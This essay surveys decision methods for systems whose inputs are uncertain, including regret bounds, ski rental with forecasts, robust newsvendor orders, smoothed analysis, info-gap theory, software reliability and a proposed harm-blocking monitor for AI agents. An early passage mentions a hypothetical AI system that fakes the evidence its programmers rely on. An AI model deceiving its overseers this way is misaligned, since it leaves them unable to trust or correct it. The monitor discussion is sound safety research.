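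Steinhardt thought this was a poor test, because nobody could say without a lot of vague argument whether any method would pass it. He also expected an agent with roughly human intelligence to cope with changes of context, though another commenter replied that people very often make mistakes when the context changes. He still sketched an answer, in which an online learning system has an extra action, "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty such as 0.001. The system would ask whenever it was seriously uncertain and act by itself once it had learned enough. He admitted that this left open how to limit the regret of the system's other actions, but he thought Yudkowsky's proposal was no more complete.

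Suppose one expert recommends actions that make people happy, another recommends actions that produce smiles, and they have agreed a million times. When they first disagree, the regret bound gives no reason to follow one instead of the other, and a wrong choice adds only one mistake to a record of a million rounds. A Bayesian can't use the record to choose between them either. Both hypotheses predicted the same evidence, so their relative probabilities are still the ones in the prior.

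Asking the programmers would help at this point if the system is considering both hypotheses and the programmers can judge the action correctly. In Yudkowsky's story, neither condition is certain to hold, and the system has been faking the evidence the programmers would use.

Steinhardt argued that nobody can escape this problem without making assumptions. For any theory about what your actions will do, a slightly more complicated theory fits everything observed so far but predicts disaster if you take the next step. A Bayesian gives the second theory a low prior probability, which Steinhardt thought ignored the problem instead of solving it. He wanted people to ask which assumptions they would accept before taking an action that might have extreme effects.

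The guarantees of online learning depend on repeated, accurate feedback and on mistakes that the system and its users can survive. The bound on regret per input also takes longer to become useful as the cost of a mistake rises. A can save at most 10 per input. If an awkward input costs A 1,000, the bound falls below 10 after about 3,400 inputs. If it costs A 1,000,000, that takes about 3.5 billion. If one awkward input destroys the system, there are no later rounds in which to make up the loss.

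### A sorter that gets faster

A sorting program can experiment more safely, because a wrong guess about its inputs only slows it down. In *Self-Improving Algorithms*, Ailon, Chazelle and colleagues (2009) designed a sorter that starts with an ordinary worst-case guarantee and learns from the lists it receives. They assume each list has n numbers and each position has its own distribution, which the programmer doesn't know. The first number might come from one sensor and the second from another. The numbers must be independent of one another, both within a list and across lists.

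Roughgarden (2010), in *Self-Improving Algorithms*, a lecture on this work, explains the method step by step:

1. The program sorts the first few lists with MergeSort. It also combines all their numbers into one long sorted list and picks n evenly spaced entries from it. These become the boundaries between "buckets", or ranges of values, that will each receive only a few numbers from a typical future list.
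2. It sorts more lists in the usual way while counting how often the number in each position falls into each bucket. From these counts it builds a separate search procedure for each position, which checks the most common buckets first.
3. It then uses these procedures to put each new number in its bucket, sorts the few numbers in each bucket, and joins the buckets together.

After training, the average time to sort a list of n numbers is proportional to n + H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the order of the numbers. Any method based on comparisons must make at least H comparisons on average, and it also needs time proportional to n to write out the answer. The program is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible average time for such methods on its own inputs. In the worst case it takes time proportional to n log n, both during training and afterwards. Training fails with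 probability at most 1/n, and the program may then not reach the faster average.

Ailon and his co-authors give an example in which this makes a large difference. Each position in the list has two possible values, chosen at random once and then fixed. Each new list takes one of the two values in each position, with equal probability. Any single list looks random, so a method that looks for patterns within lists gains nothing. But 1,000 positions can produce at most 2^1000 different orders, so H is at most 1,000 bits, compared with about 8,530 if all orders were equally likely. The self-improving sorter can exploit this because it stores which values each position usually has.

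The main criticism of the model is that independence is a strong assumption, as Roughgarden says in his lecture. Temperatures in neighbouring towns, for example, rise and fall together. But the designer can't simply drop the assumption. Ailon and his co-authors proved that a sorter that reached the best average time for every possible distribution would need storage that grows exponentially, because there are too many distributions to tell apart. Even with independent numbers, the storage has to grow faster than n.

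*A Generalization of Self-Improving Algorithms* (Cheng, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) relaxes the independence assumption. It lets positions belong to hidden groups, where the numbers in a group can all depend on one unknown quantity, such as the weather in a region. The groups must still be independent of one another, and the numbers must depend on that quantity in a reasonably regular way. The sorter's average time is again proportional to n + H, though it may need a much longer training phase.

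Both versions also assume that the source of the lists stays the same and does not respond to the sorter. If the source changes substantially, the program has to train again. An adversary could remove the gain in speed by changing the lists after training, but Ailon's sorter would still sort every list correctly and within its worst-case limit. A designer could release it without any record of use because MergeSort handles the first lists acceptably. Training a system in service would be much harder to justify if it had no such fallback.

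### Renting or buying skis

A designer can use a forecast, perhaps from a machine-learning model trained on similar systems, instead of waiting for the system to learn. Researchers often study this with the *ski rental* problem, in which renting skis costs 1 a day, buying them costs b, and the skier doesn't know how long the season will last. A company deciding whether to rent or buy servers faces a similar choice.

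A skier who knew how long the season would last would buy at once if it was at least b days and otherwise rent. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b. If skis cost 1 a day to rent and 100 to buy, and the season ends on day 100, the skier pays 99 in rent and 100 for the skis, almost twice the best possible cost of 100. No fixed rule can guarantee a ratio of actual cost to best possible cost below about 2. By choosing the buying day at random, the skier can lower the largest expected ratio to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58.

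A forecast can improve on this, but only if the skier uses it carefully. A skier who simply trusts a forecast of 99 days will rent throughout. If the season then lasts 1,000 days, the skier pays 1,000 instead of 100, and the ratio grows without limit as the season gets longer. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 paper) uses a number λ between 0 and 1 to control how far the skier trusts the forecast, with smaller values meaning more trust. The skier buys on day λb if the forecast is at least b days and on day b/λ if it is shorter, rounding up in both cases.

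Suppose b is 100, λ is 0.5 and the forecast is for a long season. The skier buys on day 50 and pays 49 + 100 = 149 in total. If the season lasts at least 100 days, that is about 1.5 times the best cost. The worst outcome is a season that ends on day 50, because renting throughout would have cost 50 and the skier has paid almost three times that. If the forecast is for a short season, the skier waits until day 200 to buy. A season that ends on that day costs 299 instead of 100, again about three times the best cost.

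In general, the skier pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost however wrong the forecast is. Researchers call the first property *consistency* and the second *robustness*. The table includes the randomised version, with figures for large b.

| λ | Fixed rule, forecast right | Fixed rule, any forecast | Randomised, forecast right | Randomised, any forecast |
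|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.27 | 2.54 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.10 | 5.52 |

Unlike a regret bound, these limits apply from the first season. But choosing λ requires a judgement about the forecaster, so a designer who has avoided a prior over the length of the season still needs a probability that the forecast is right. If every season were as bad as the limits allow, the fixed rule with λ = 0.5 would beat the rule without a forecast only if the forecast was right more than two thirds of the time. With λ = 0.2, the forecast would have to be right more than five sixths of the time.

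### More detailed forecasts

Li, Christianson and Li (2025) report in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* that Wei and Zhang proved no rule can improve one of these two limits without worsening the other. But these limits are for the least favorable forecast, and a skier who has received a particular forecast may be able to do better. Suppose the forecast is for a 60-day season, with b = 100 and λ = 0.5. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, the skier would wait until day 200 to buy. Buying on day 100 instead would cost the same if the forecast is right, because the season would end before either day, and would reduce the worst ratio from about 3 to about 2. Li and colleagues designed a rule that finds the best available trade-off for each forecast.

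That improvement has a drawback when the forecast is slightly wrong. If the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 100, buying on day 100 costs 199, while someone who planned to wait until day 200 would pay only 100. Li and his co-authors therefore also propose requiring good performance when the forecast is within a small distance of the truth. They work this out for another problem, in which a seller must decide when to accept a price without knowing later offers.

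Two papers from 2026 replace the single number with a full probability distribution. Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, give an example in which skis cost 1 a day to rent and 3 to buy, and the season lasts one day with probability 0.8 and five days with probability 0.2. Buying at once costs 3, and always renting costs 1.8 on average. Renting on the first day and buying on the second if the season continues costs 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 on average. No single predicted length would lead to that plan, because someone certain of the length would either buy at once or never buy.

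Kim and Fan calculate the best buying day under the forecast and then, if necessary, move it into the range from λb to b/λ. Even if the prior is bad, the skier never pays more than about 1 + 1/λ times the best cost. In one of their examples, where λ is 1/3 and the season is equally likely to last 2b/3 or 2b days, their plan costs about 1.17b on average, compared with 1.33b for the 2018 rule. In tests on several artificial distributions, they report costs roughly 5 to 20 per cent closer to the ideal than earlier methods when the forecast was right, with the same protection against bad forecasts. The tests don't show how often a real forecaster would supply a distribution that good.

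In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, Cui and Dinitz (2026) measure the extra cost compared with the best plan for the true distribution. Their method takes the best buying day under the forecast and waits about √b days longer. For example, suppose the forecast is that half of all seasons end on day 2 and the rest are very long, so the skier plans to buy on day 3. If the short seasons really end on day 3, a skier who follows that plan will buy skis and use them for only one day in half of all seasons. Waiting costs at most √b in extra rent and keeps small errors like this from becoming expensive. The method also buys earlier if the forecast gives the season a very low probability of lasting until the planned day.

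The extra cost is at most of order √b if the forecast is right and at most of order b log b however wrong it is, where b is the price of the skis. Cui and Dinitz prove that any method that achieves the first bound must risk an extra cost of the order of the second. For skis that cost 10,000, the bounds are about 100 and 92,000, apart from constant factors. Someone who ignored the forecast and bought on the first day would never pay more than 10,000 extra, so a method that benefits this much from a good forecast can do worse with a bad one than if it had ignored the forecast and bought immediately.

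For skiers who don't want that risk, Cui and Dinitz provide a version with a trust parameter λ, which again limits the cost to 1 + 1/λ times that of the best plan. A company that makes many such decisions could treat different values of λ as experts and learn which has worked best. In its first season it would have no record to learn from, so it would choose λ based on how much it trusted the forecaster.

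## What can be done with partial knowledge of the inputs?

Designers often know something about the inputs, such as a shop's forecast of average demand or an engineer's single estimate of a load, but not enough to state a prior. They can put every distribution consistent with that knowledge into an ambiguity set and apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which picks the design with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in the set. Before the system is in use, they have to choose the set without measurements.

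### Ordering stock for an unlaunched product

A shop has to order a new product before anyone has bought it. Each unit costs $4 and sells for $10, and unsold units are worthless. Researchers call this the *newsvendor problem*, after a newspaper seller who buys the day's copies each morning. Suppose the shop expects demand to average 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 300, but knows nothing else about the distribution. In *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), the economist Herbert Scarf found the order with the highest worst-case expected profit across all distributions with that mean and standard deviation.

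Let μ be the mean, σ the standard deviation, and η the fraction of the price that is profit, here 0.6. Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give Scarf's formula as

$$q = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta - 1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}},$$

provided η is greater than σ²/(μ² + σ²). For smaller values of η, the shop should order nothing. In the example, the formula gives 1,000 + 150 × 0.41, or about 1,061 units. A Bayesian with a normal prior orders enough to meet demand with probability η, which is about 1,076 units.

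The worst distribution for an order of 1,061 units has only two possible levels of demand, 755 units with probability 60 per cent and 1,367 with probability 40 per cent. Das and colleagues quote critics who worry that a shop guarding against such an unrealistic case will do badly in more likely ones. The table shows how much difference guarding against the worst case makes in this example, and how much it makes if each unit costs only 20 cents, or 2 per cent of the price.

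| Unit cost | Method | Order | Expected profit if demand is normal | Lowest expected profit in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | Normal prior | 1,076 | $4,841 | $4,529 |
| $4.00 | Scarf's formula | 1,061 | $4,840 | $4,530 |
| $0.20 | Normal prior | 1,616 | $9,655 | $9,331 |
| $0.20 | Scarf's formula | 2,029 | $9,594 | $9,380 |

At $4, the two methods are almost interchangeable. At 20 cents, Scarf's formula gives an order about 413 units larger, because the shop now wants to run out only rarely, and how often it runs out depends on the tail of the distribution. Demand exceeds 1,616 about 2 per cent of the time under the normal prior, but up to 19 per cent of the time under other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation. Expected profit still differs by less than 1 per cent either way, since spare units are so cheap, but the choice of method would matter more if the product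 were a medicine and running out harmed patients.

When profit margins are thin, Scarf's formula gives a smaller order than the normal prior does. If a unit costs $9.50, the normal prior still supports an order of about 507 units. Scarf's formula gives zero, because any positive order would lead to an expected loss under some distribution in the set.

Das and colleagues explain that Scarf's worst-case order is also the order a Bayesian would place under a single prior, whatever the unit cost. With these numbers, that prior gives an 8 per cent chance of no demand and a 2.1 per cent chance of demand above 2,000, roughly 50 times the chance under the normal prior. Its variance is infinite, so it isn't in the ambiguity set, where every distribution has a standard deviation of 300. Allowing for such heavy tails can be useful protection. When Das and colleagues mixed a small share of a heavy-tailed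 distribution into an otherwise standard one, the robust order did better at high service levels than the order optimal for the standard distribution.

For a product that has not launched, the mean and standard deviation of demand are forecasts, and Das and colleagues call the resulting set of distributions a subjective input. At a unit cost of 20 cents, doubling the forecast standard deviation to 600 raises the order from 2,029 to about 3,057. Scarf's guarantee holds for any distribution with the forecast mean and standard deviation, but no longer applies if either forecast is wrong.

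### A prior that may be partly wrong

A designer who has a best-guess prior can build the set around it. Statisticians do this in *robust Bayesian analysis*, which Berger, in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs, including the prior. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) consider priors of the form

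$$\pi = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, q,$$

where π₀ is the expert's stated prior, q is some other distribution, and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the expert considers possible. The analyst works out how far the answer can move as q varies.

Design A, described earlier, costs 10 on ordinary inputs and 1,000 on awkward ones, while Design B always costs 20. Suppose the expert's prior implies that 0.5 per cent of inputs will be awkward, so A's expected cost is 14.95. If ε is 10 per cent and q can be anything, A's expected cost lies between 14.46, when q rules out awkward inputs, and 113.46, when q makes every input awkward. B's cost of 20 is inside that range, so the expert's prior is too unreliable to settle the choice. A designer who goes by the worst case in the range will choose A only if ε is below about 0.5 per cent.

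Experts can usually rule out some of these possibilities. If an expert is sure that no more than a tenth of inputs will be awkward, A's expected cost under q is at most 109, and the designer can choose A even with ε just above 5 per cent. But Alpert and Raiffa's experiments suggest that people tend to be overconfident about such limits. If the expert's prior has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, A's worst expected cost is 33.76 even with that limit, and B is the better choice.

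After data arrive, the range of answers depends on how well the data fit the prior. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*, considers an unknown quantity with a normal prior of mean 0 and variance 2, and a single reading with error variance 1. He sets ε to 10 per cent and requires every prior in the set to have a single peak at 0. If the reading is 1, the original prior gives a 95 per cent chance that the quantity lies in a certain interval, and the other priors give between 94.5 and 95.1 per cent. If the reading is 3, which is surprising under the original prior, the corresponding range is 86.1 to 96.3 per cent.

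In Sivaganesan's engineering example, an expert thinks the mean lifetime of an electronic component is most likely 1,000 hours, and five test components last 6,500 hours in total. With the same ε, the probability that the mean lifetime exceeds 800 hours is between 91 and 96 per cent. A buyer may well find that range narrow enough to act on. A designer with no test results has only the range implied by the prior and ε.

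Larger sets of priors can make the answers unstable. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, describe a partial conflict between robustness and learning. An analyst can keep the answers stable by tightly limiting how much the priors disagree about the probability of the data, but then the analyst can't learn anything from the data. Relaxing the limit makes learning possible, but the answers can then change greatly with the choice of prior.

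### From sets of priors to optimisation

Operations researchers use the same worst-case average under the name *distributionally robust optimisation*. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), researchers commonly credit Scarf with the idea, and early work, like his, mostly used sets of distributions defined by averages and similar quantities. Other sets contain every distribution within a distance of a reference distribution that the designer chooses. At distance zero, only the reference distribution is left. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) describes the same adjustment for contaminated priors, where setting ε to 0 gives ordinary Bayesian analysis and setting it to 1 gives full ambiguity.

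Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, set out the connection with contaminated priors explicitly. If the set contains every mixture of a reference distribution P and a share ε of anything else, the worst average cost of a design d is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\sum_x P(x)\,c(d,x) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_x c(d,x).$$

This is a weighted average of the Bayesian and minimax criteria. Chen and colleagues note that ε can stand for the probability that the source of information is unreliable, so the designer can ask an expert how likely that is.

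The kind of error the designer allows for can matter more than its size. Suppose again that 0.5 per cent of inputs in the reference distribution are awkward and ε is 10 per cent. If an opponent may replace a tenth of the inputs with anything, A's worst average cost is 113.46. If the opponent may only delete a tenth of the reference distribution and rescale the rest, the share of awkward inputs rises to at most 0.56 per cent and A's average cost to at most 15.50. Allowing replacement suits a designer who fears that the reference distribution leaves out some kinds of input. Allowing only deletion is appropriate when the reference distribution includes some spurious ordinary inputs but is otherwise sound.

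The formula is no use if a design's cost has no upper limit, because the second term is then infinite for any ε above zero. Chen and colleagues avoid this by learning from data a region that contains most of the inputs, applying the worst case only inside it, and bounding the cost outside it separately. In experiments on inventory, house prices and the classification of online comments, they report better results on new data than with standard robust methods. But the method needs at least 738 observations just to certify, with 95 per cent confidence, that the region contains 95 per cent of the probability. The designer of an unbuilt system has no observations and must set the limits by judgement, like the programmer who had to impose a maximum message length.

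An expert may find it easier to give a range for the probability of each kind of input. *Scenario Reduction for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes sets that give each scenario a lowest and a highest probability. Suppose a design costs 10 on ordinary inputs, 50 on large ones and 1,000 on malformed ones, and an expert thinks that 90 to 99 per cent of inputs will be ordinary, 1 to 8 per cent large and at most 0.5 per cent malformed. In the worst case, the shares are 91.5, 8 and 0.5 per cent and the average cost is 18.15, so the design beats one that always costs 20. With many scenarios, the designer can find the worst case by linear programming. The paper's aim is to reduce the number of scenarios so that the problem stays small enough to solve.

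A designer can also be cautious while keeping a single prior. *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) reviews this approach, called *Bayesian risk optimisation*, before combining it with ambiguity sets. Suppose the designer thinks that the share of awkward inputs is equally likely to be zero or 1.5 per cent. A's average cost is then either 10 or 24.85. An ordinary Bayesian takes the mean, 17.43, and chooses A. A designer who gives all the weight to the worse half of these possibilities chooses B. This approach requires the designer to supply both a prior and a rule for how much weight to give the bad possibilities.

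### Smoothed analysis

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed a different compromise in 2001. In their *smoothed analysis*, an adversary picks the input, then chance adds a little noise to it. If x is the adversary's input, g is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise, the algorithm's *smoothed* running time is

$$\max_x \; E_g\,[\,t(x + \sigma g)\,].$$

The smoothed measure equals the ordinary worst case when σ is zero, and becomes an average over random inputs when σ is so large that the noise swamps the adversary's input. Roughgarden points out that each choice the adversary could make produces one input distribution, so a good smoothed bound holds for all of these distributions. They make up the ambiguity set, which the theorist supplies by choosing the noise.

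Suppose a program takes one second unless a certain input number is within a millionth of a bad value, in which case it takes an hour. An adversary can always choose the bad value. If noise then moves the number by up to 0.005 in either direction, with all amounts equally likely, the chance of staying in the bad range is 1 in 5,000 and the average time is 1.72 seconds. Noise helps here because very few of the inputs near the bad value are slow. It doesn't help a Quicksort that always picks the first item as its pivot when the list is the numbers 1 to 1,000 in order, because changing each number by less than 0.5 leaves the list in order and just as slow to sort.

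Spielman and Teng applied the idea to the simplex method, which is fast in practice but can take exponential time. The adversary picks a linear program with d variables and n constraints, scaled so that the numbers in each constraint are not too large. Normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ then changes every number in the constraints independently. They proved that a version of the method takes at most on the order of

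$$\sigma^{-30}\, d^{55}\, n^{86}$$

steps on average, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound is polynomial, but far too large to be a forecast of actual running time. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, lowered it to the order of

$$\sigma^{-1/2}\, d^{11/4} (\log n)^{7/4}.$$

Making the noise 100 times smaller multiplies the original bound on the number of steps by 10^60, the best previous bound, from 2023, by 1,000, and the new bound by 10. Bach and Huiberts also proved that no simplex method can depend on the noise much less than the new bound does. Their proof uses problems with an enormous number of constraints, about 10^26 for ten variables and noise of 0.01, so it does not rule out better results on problems of ordinary size.

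A few months later, in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025), the same two researchers and two colleagues questioned whether the noise is realistic. They observe that in most practical linear programs, less than 0.1 per cent of the entries are non-zero. In a factory's limit on steel, for example, the entries for products that contain no steel are zero. Smoothed analysis adds noise to the zeros too, which makes every entry non-zero. Adding noise only to the non-zero entries would be more realistic, but then the guarantee can fail. On Klee and Minty's problem, one well-known version of the simplex method still takes exponential time with this noise.

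It is also suspicious that the theoretical bound improves as the noise grows, because software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible, since rounding can slow the method down. The numbers in real problems are not independent either. In one standard test problem, changing the imprecise-looking numbers in a single constraint by as little as 0.1 per cent each made the original solution violate that constraint by 150 per cent on average. Bach and colleagues conclude that the numbers probably have exact relationships that independent noise destroys.

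Bach and colleagues propose an alternative, *by-the-book analysis*, in which the theorist first studies how people write their inputs and how programmers implement the algorithm, then proves a bound from assumptions based on those observations. For the simplex method, they read textbooks, manuals and source code and interviewed developers. They found that good implementations accept tiny violations of the constraints and make small changes to the constraints' limits. They proved that with such features, and with suitably scaled inputs, the expected running time is polynomial. Part of the noise then comes from the algorithm, so the theorist doesn't have to assume that this part is already in the inputs. This approach is often open to someone designing a new component for an existing field, but not to someone designing an entirely new kind of system, who has no manuals to read.

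### Prices without a prior

Auction theorists face a similar problem because the seller's best rules depend on how much bidders are willing to pay. In 1987 the economist Robert Wilson urged other economists to rely less on the assumption that everyone in a market knows such details. Under what is now called the *Wilson doctrine*, a good auction should work well without knowledge of the exact distribution of bidders' values. Roughgarden describes an auction as *prior-independent* if its expected revenue is close to the best possible for every distribution in a wide class.

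A seller can set a reasonably good price from a single observation. Suppose one buyer will purchase an item if its price is no higher than the buyer's private value. The seller knows only one value drawn at random from the distribution of values, and uses it as the price. In 2010 Peerapong Dhangwatnotai, Tim Roughgarden and Qiqi Yan proved that this earns, on average, at least half as much as the best price for the true distribution, provided the distribution is *regular*.

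The proof uses a curve. For each probability of sale s between 0 and 1, let R(s) be the expected revenue from the price that sells with probability s. A distribution is regular if this curve is concave, meaning that it never dips below a straight line between two of its points. If the price is a random draw from the distribution of values, its probability of sale is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The expected revenue is therefore the area under the curve. Because the curve is concave, it lies above the triangle that joins its highest point, R*, to the two ends of the base, so

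$$\int_0^1 R(s)\,ds \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}R^*.$$

If values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the best price is $50, which earns $25 on average. A price equal to one sampled value earns about $16.67 on average, or two thirds as much. For regular distributions in general, a sampled price is guaranteed to earn only half as much as the best price. If the chance that a buyer's value is at least v dollars is 1/(v + 1), average revenue approaches $1 as the price rises, while a sampled price earns 50 cents on average.

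Regularity rules out distributions where a few buyers account for most of the possible revenue. Suppose 1 per cent of buyers value the item at $10,000 and the rest at $1. The best price is $10,000, which earns $100 on average. A sampled price is nearly always $1, and the average revenue is $1.99, about 2 per cent of the best. Regularity is partial knowledge that the seller has to supply, and someone selling a new product may have no evidence for it.

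The one observation can come from another bidder instead of past sales. In a *second-price* auction with two bidders, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, so each bidder faces a price drawn from the distribution of the other's values. If both values come independently from the same regular distribution, each bidder pays at least R*/2 on average, and the seller earns at least R*. No auction of one item to these two bidders can earn more than 2R* on average, so the seller is guaranteed at least half the best possible expected revenue without any prior data about the market. With values spread evenly from $0 to $100, the second-price auction earns about $33.33 on average and the best auction about $41.67. Roughgarden (2014) mentions similar results for sorting and network design in *The Top 10 List*, where a few samples are enough to do well.

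### Info-gap theory

Engineers may have an estimate of the inputs without knowing how far it could be from the truth. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap theory* for this situation. The designer sets a minimum acceptable performance and works out how wrong the estimate can be before a design falls short of it, rather than choosing the size of the ambiguity set.

Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, starts with an estimate ũ of the unknown quantity and a family of sets U(α, ũ) around it. The sets contain possible values of the quantity, such as loads, and grow as α increases. If K is the highest acceptable cost, the *robustness* of design d is

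$$\hat{\alpha}(d, K) = \max\Big\{\alpha : \max_{u \in U(\alpha, \tilde{u})} c(d,u) \le K\Big\}.$$

The designer chooses the design with the largest robustness. Suppose the estimated share of awkward inputs is 0.5 per cent. If the average cost must not exceed 18, the designer chooses A, which meets the requirement until the share passes about 0.81 per cent and so has a robustness of about 0.31 percentage points. B already fails at the estimated share. If the limit is 25, A's robustness rises to about 1.02 percentage points, but the designer chooses B because it meets the requirement for every possible share.

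One of Ben-Haim's examples is a beam fixed at one end, with a fixed total mass and an uncertain load along its length. The thickness profile that minimises the greatest stress is a straight taper. If the designer allows no more than this minimum stress, any increase in the load along the whole beam breaks the requirement. If the designer accepts 20 per cent more stress, the load can be 20 per cent higher than the estimate. Ben-Haim concludes that a designer who insists on the best possible performance has no protection against errors. In this example, however, the straight taper is also the most robust shape, so the designer gains robustness by relaxing the requirement, without changing the beam.

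Moshe Sniedovich, a specialist in operations research, argues in *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* that info-gap theory is simply a form of Wald's worst-case rule. The designer chooses a design and a value of α, Nature picks the worst case within the set that α defines, and the designer wants the largest α for which the requirement still holds. In his view, Ben-Haim and a co-author reached the opposite conclusion by wrongly treating α as fixed in advance. Ben-Haim replies that α has no upper limit, so there is no overall worst case. Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, since the formula contains a worst case over every set it considers, but Ben-Haim is right that the designer needs different information for each approach. The usual minimax rule requires a limit on how bad conditions can get, while info-gap theory requires a limit on what the user can accept.

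Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the method protects only against inputs close to a guess. Suppose a designer estimates that the flow through a valve will be 100 litres a minute. Controller C works for flows from 60 to 140, and controller D for flows from 70 to 1,000. C tolerates an error of 40 litres in either direction, but D tolerates only 30, because it fails below 70. The designer therefore chooses C, even though D works over a range more than ten times as wide and the designer admits that the estimate could be badly wrong.

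Defenders answer that the analysis isn't confined to a neighbourhood, because α can grow without limit. The sets do grow without limit, but the calculation for each design stops at the failure nearest the estimate, so D gets no credit for handling flows from 140 to 1,000. If the designer measured errors as ratios instead, D would become slightly more robust than C, because C fails if the flow is more than 1.4 times the estimate, while D fails only if the flow is less than the estimate divided by about 1.43. In info-gap theory, the designer doesn't have to specify the size of the set but must still choose its shape, and that choice can decide the result, just as the choice between widths and pixel counts did for ignorance priors.

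### A cautious check on an AI agent

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a safeguard for *AI agents*, systems that choose and carry out actions by themselves. Before each action, a separate program would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. The program has a prior over hypotheses about how the world works and updates it as observations arrive. Bengio and colleagues look for a hypothesis that is both plausible and pessimistic and use it to bound the true chance of harm, whereas an ordinary Bayesian would average the chance over all the hypotheses.

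One result applies even when observations depend on one another and on the agent's actions. Let w be the prior probability of the true hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of that hypothesis never falls below δw. One divided by this posterior starts at 1/w and cannot rise on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δw) is at most δ. If a program considers every hypothesis with a posterior of at least δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ it always considers the true one. In that case, the highest chance of harm under any hypothesis it considers is at least as high as the true chance.

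Suppose w is 1 in 1,000 and δ is 1 per cent, so the program considers every hypothesis with a posterior of at least 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that one hypothesis has a posterior of 1 in 50,000 and gives an action a 30 per cent chance of causing harm. It adds only 6 in a million to the average chance of harm, but the program has to allow for the 30 per cent chance and would probably block the action. This caution would be useful in Yudkowsky's story about the system trained to make people smile. If both hypotheses about what the programmers want are above the threshold, the program will block an action that is harmful under either one.

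The threshold also determines whether the agent can do anything. Suppose the leading hypothesis has nearly all the posterior probability. A variant of the kind Steinhardt described fits the same observations but predicts that a proposed action will lead to disaster, and it takes 20 more bits to describe. Under a prior that favours simplicity, the variant is about a million times less probable, and the observations so far can't change that ratio. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the program ignores the variant. But if the designer wants the guarantee to hold for a true hypothesis whose prior probability is only one in a million, the threshold falls to 1 in 100 million. The program must then block the action, along with every other action for which somebody could describe a similar disaster.

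The designer therefore has to estimate the true hypothesis's prior probability without knowing which hypothesis is true. If the estimate is too high, the threshold may exclude the true hypothesis. If the true hypothesis isn't on the program's list, w is zero and the guarantee gives no bound on the chance of harm.

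## How is the reliability of a safety-critical system argued before it has run?

Before allowing a new nuclear plant, railway or aircraft to operate, regulators often want a figure for how reliable its control systems will be. This caused difficulty in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose main protection system used software to shut down the reactor in an emergency. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that the system was originally required to fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 emergencies, but experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could claim more reliability for a simpler hardware backup system. The regulators accepted that figure because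 the developers had built and checked the software carefully. Engineers tested it on a realistic sample of emergencies only after the plant had its licence.

The figure in dispute was the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when someone or something needs it to act. If a share p_i of these demands is of type i, and the system fails on that type with probability q_i, the overall figure is

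$$Q = \sum_i p_i\, q_i .$$

The shares p_i are the operational profile, so the same software can have different failure probabilities in different plants. Suppose it fails on 1 in 1,000 coolant leaks and 1 in 100,000 power cuts. It then fails about once in 50,000 demands if leaks make up 1 per cent of emergencies, and about once in 2,000 if they make up half. For a new plant these shares are forecasts, and even an old plant may have few records of serious emergencies because they are rare.

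### What a run of successful tests shows

Engineers can estimate the failure probability by simulating demands. A system that fails with probability q will pass N independent tests in a row with probability (1 − q)^N. To claim with 99 per cent confidence that the probability is below q, they need enough successful tests that

$$(1-q)^N \le 0.01 .$$

For a limit of 1 in 1,000 this takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and for 1 in 10,000 it takes about 46,050.

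The 99 per cent means that a system exactly at the limit would pass all the tests only once in 100 attempts. It is not the probability that this particular system is within the limit, which would require a prior. A Bayesian who initially treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would be 99 per cent sure that the system is within the limit after one test fewer. But that prior assigns a 50 per cent probability to the system failing more than half the time, which few engineers would believe of a system they were about to test.

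A good system can also fail the test. If its true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the limit, it still has about a 37 per cent chance of failing at least once in 46,050 tests. After a failure, engineers have to correct the software and start again, as Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) explain in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*.

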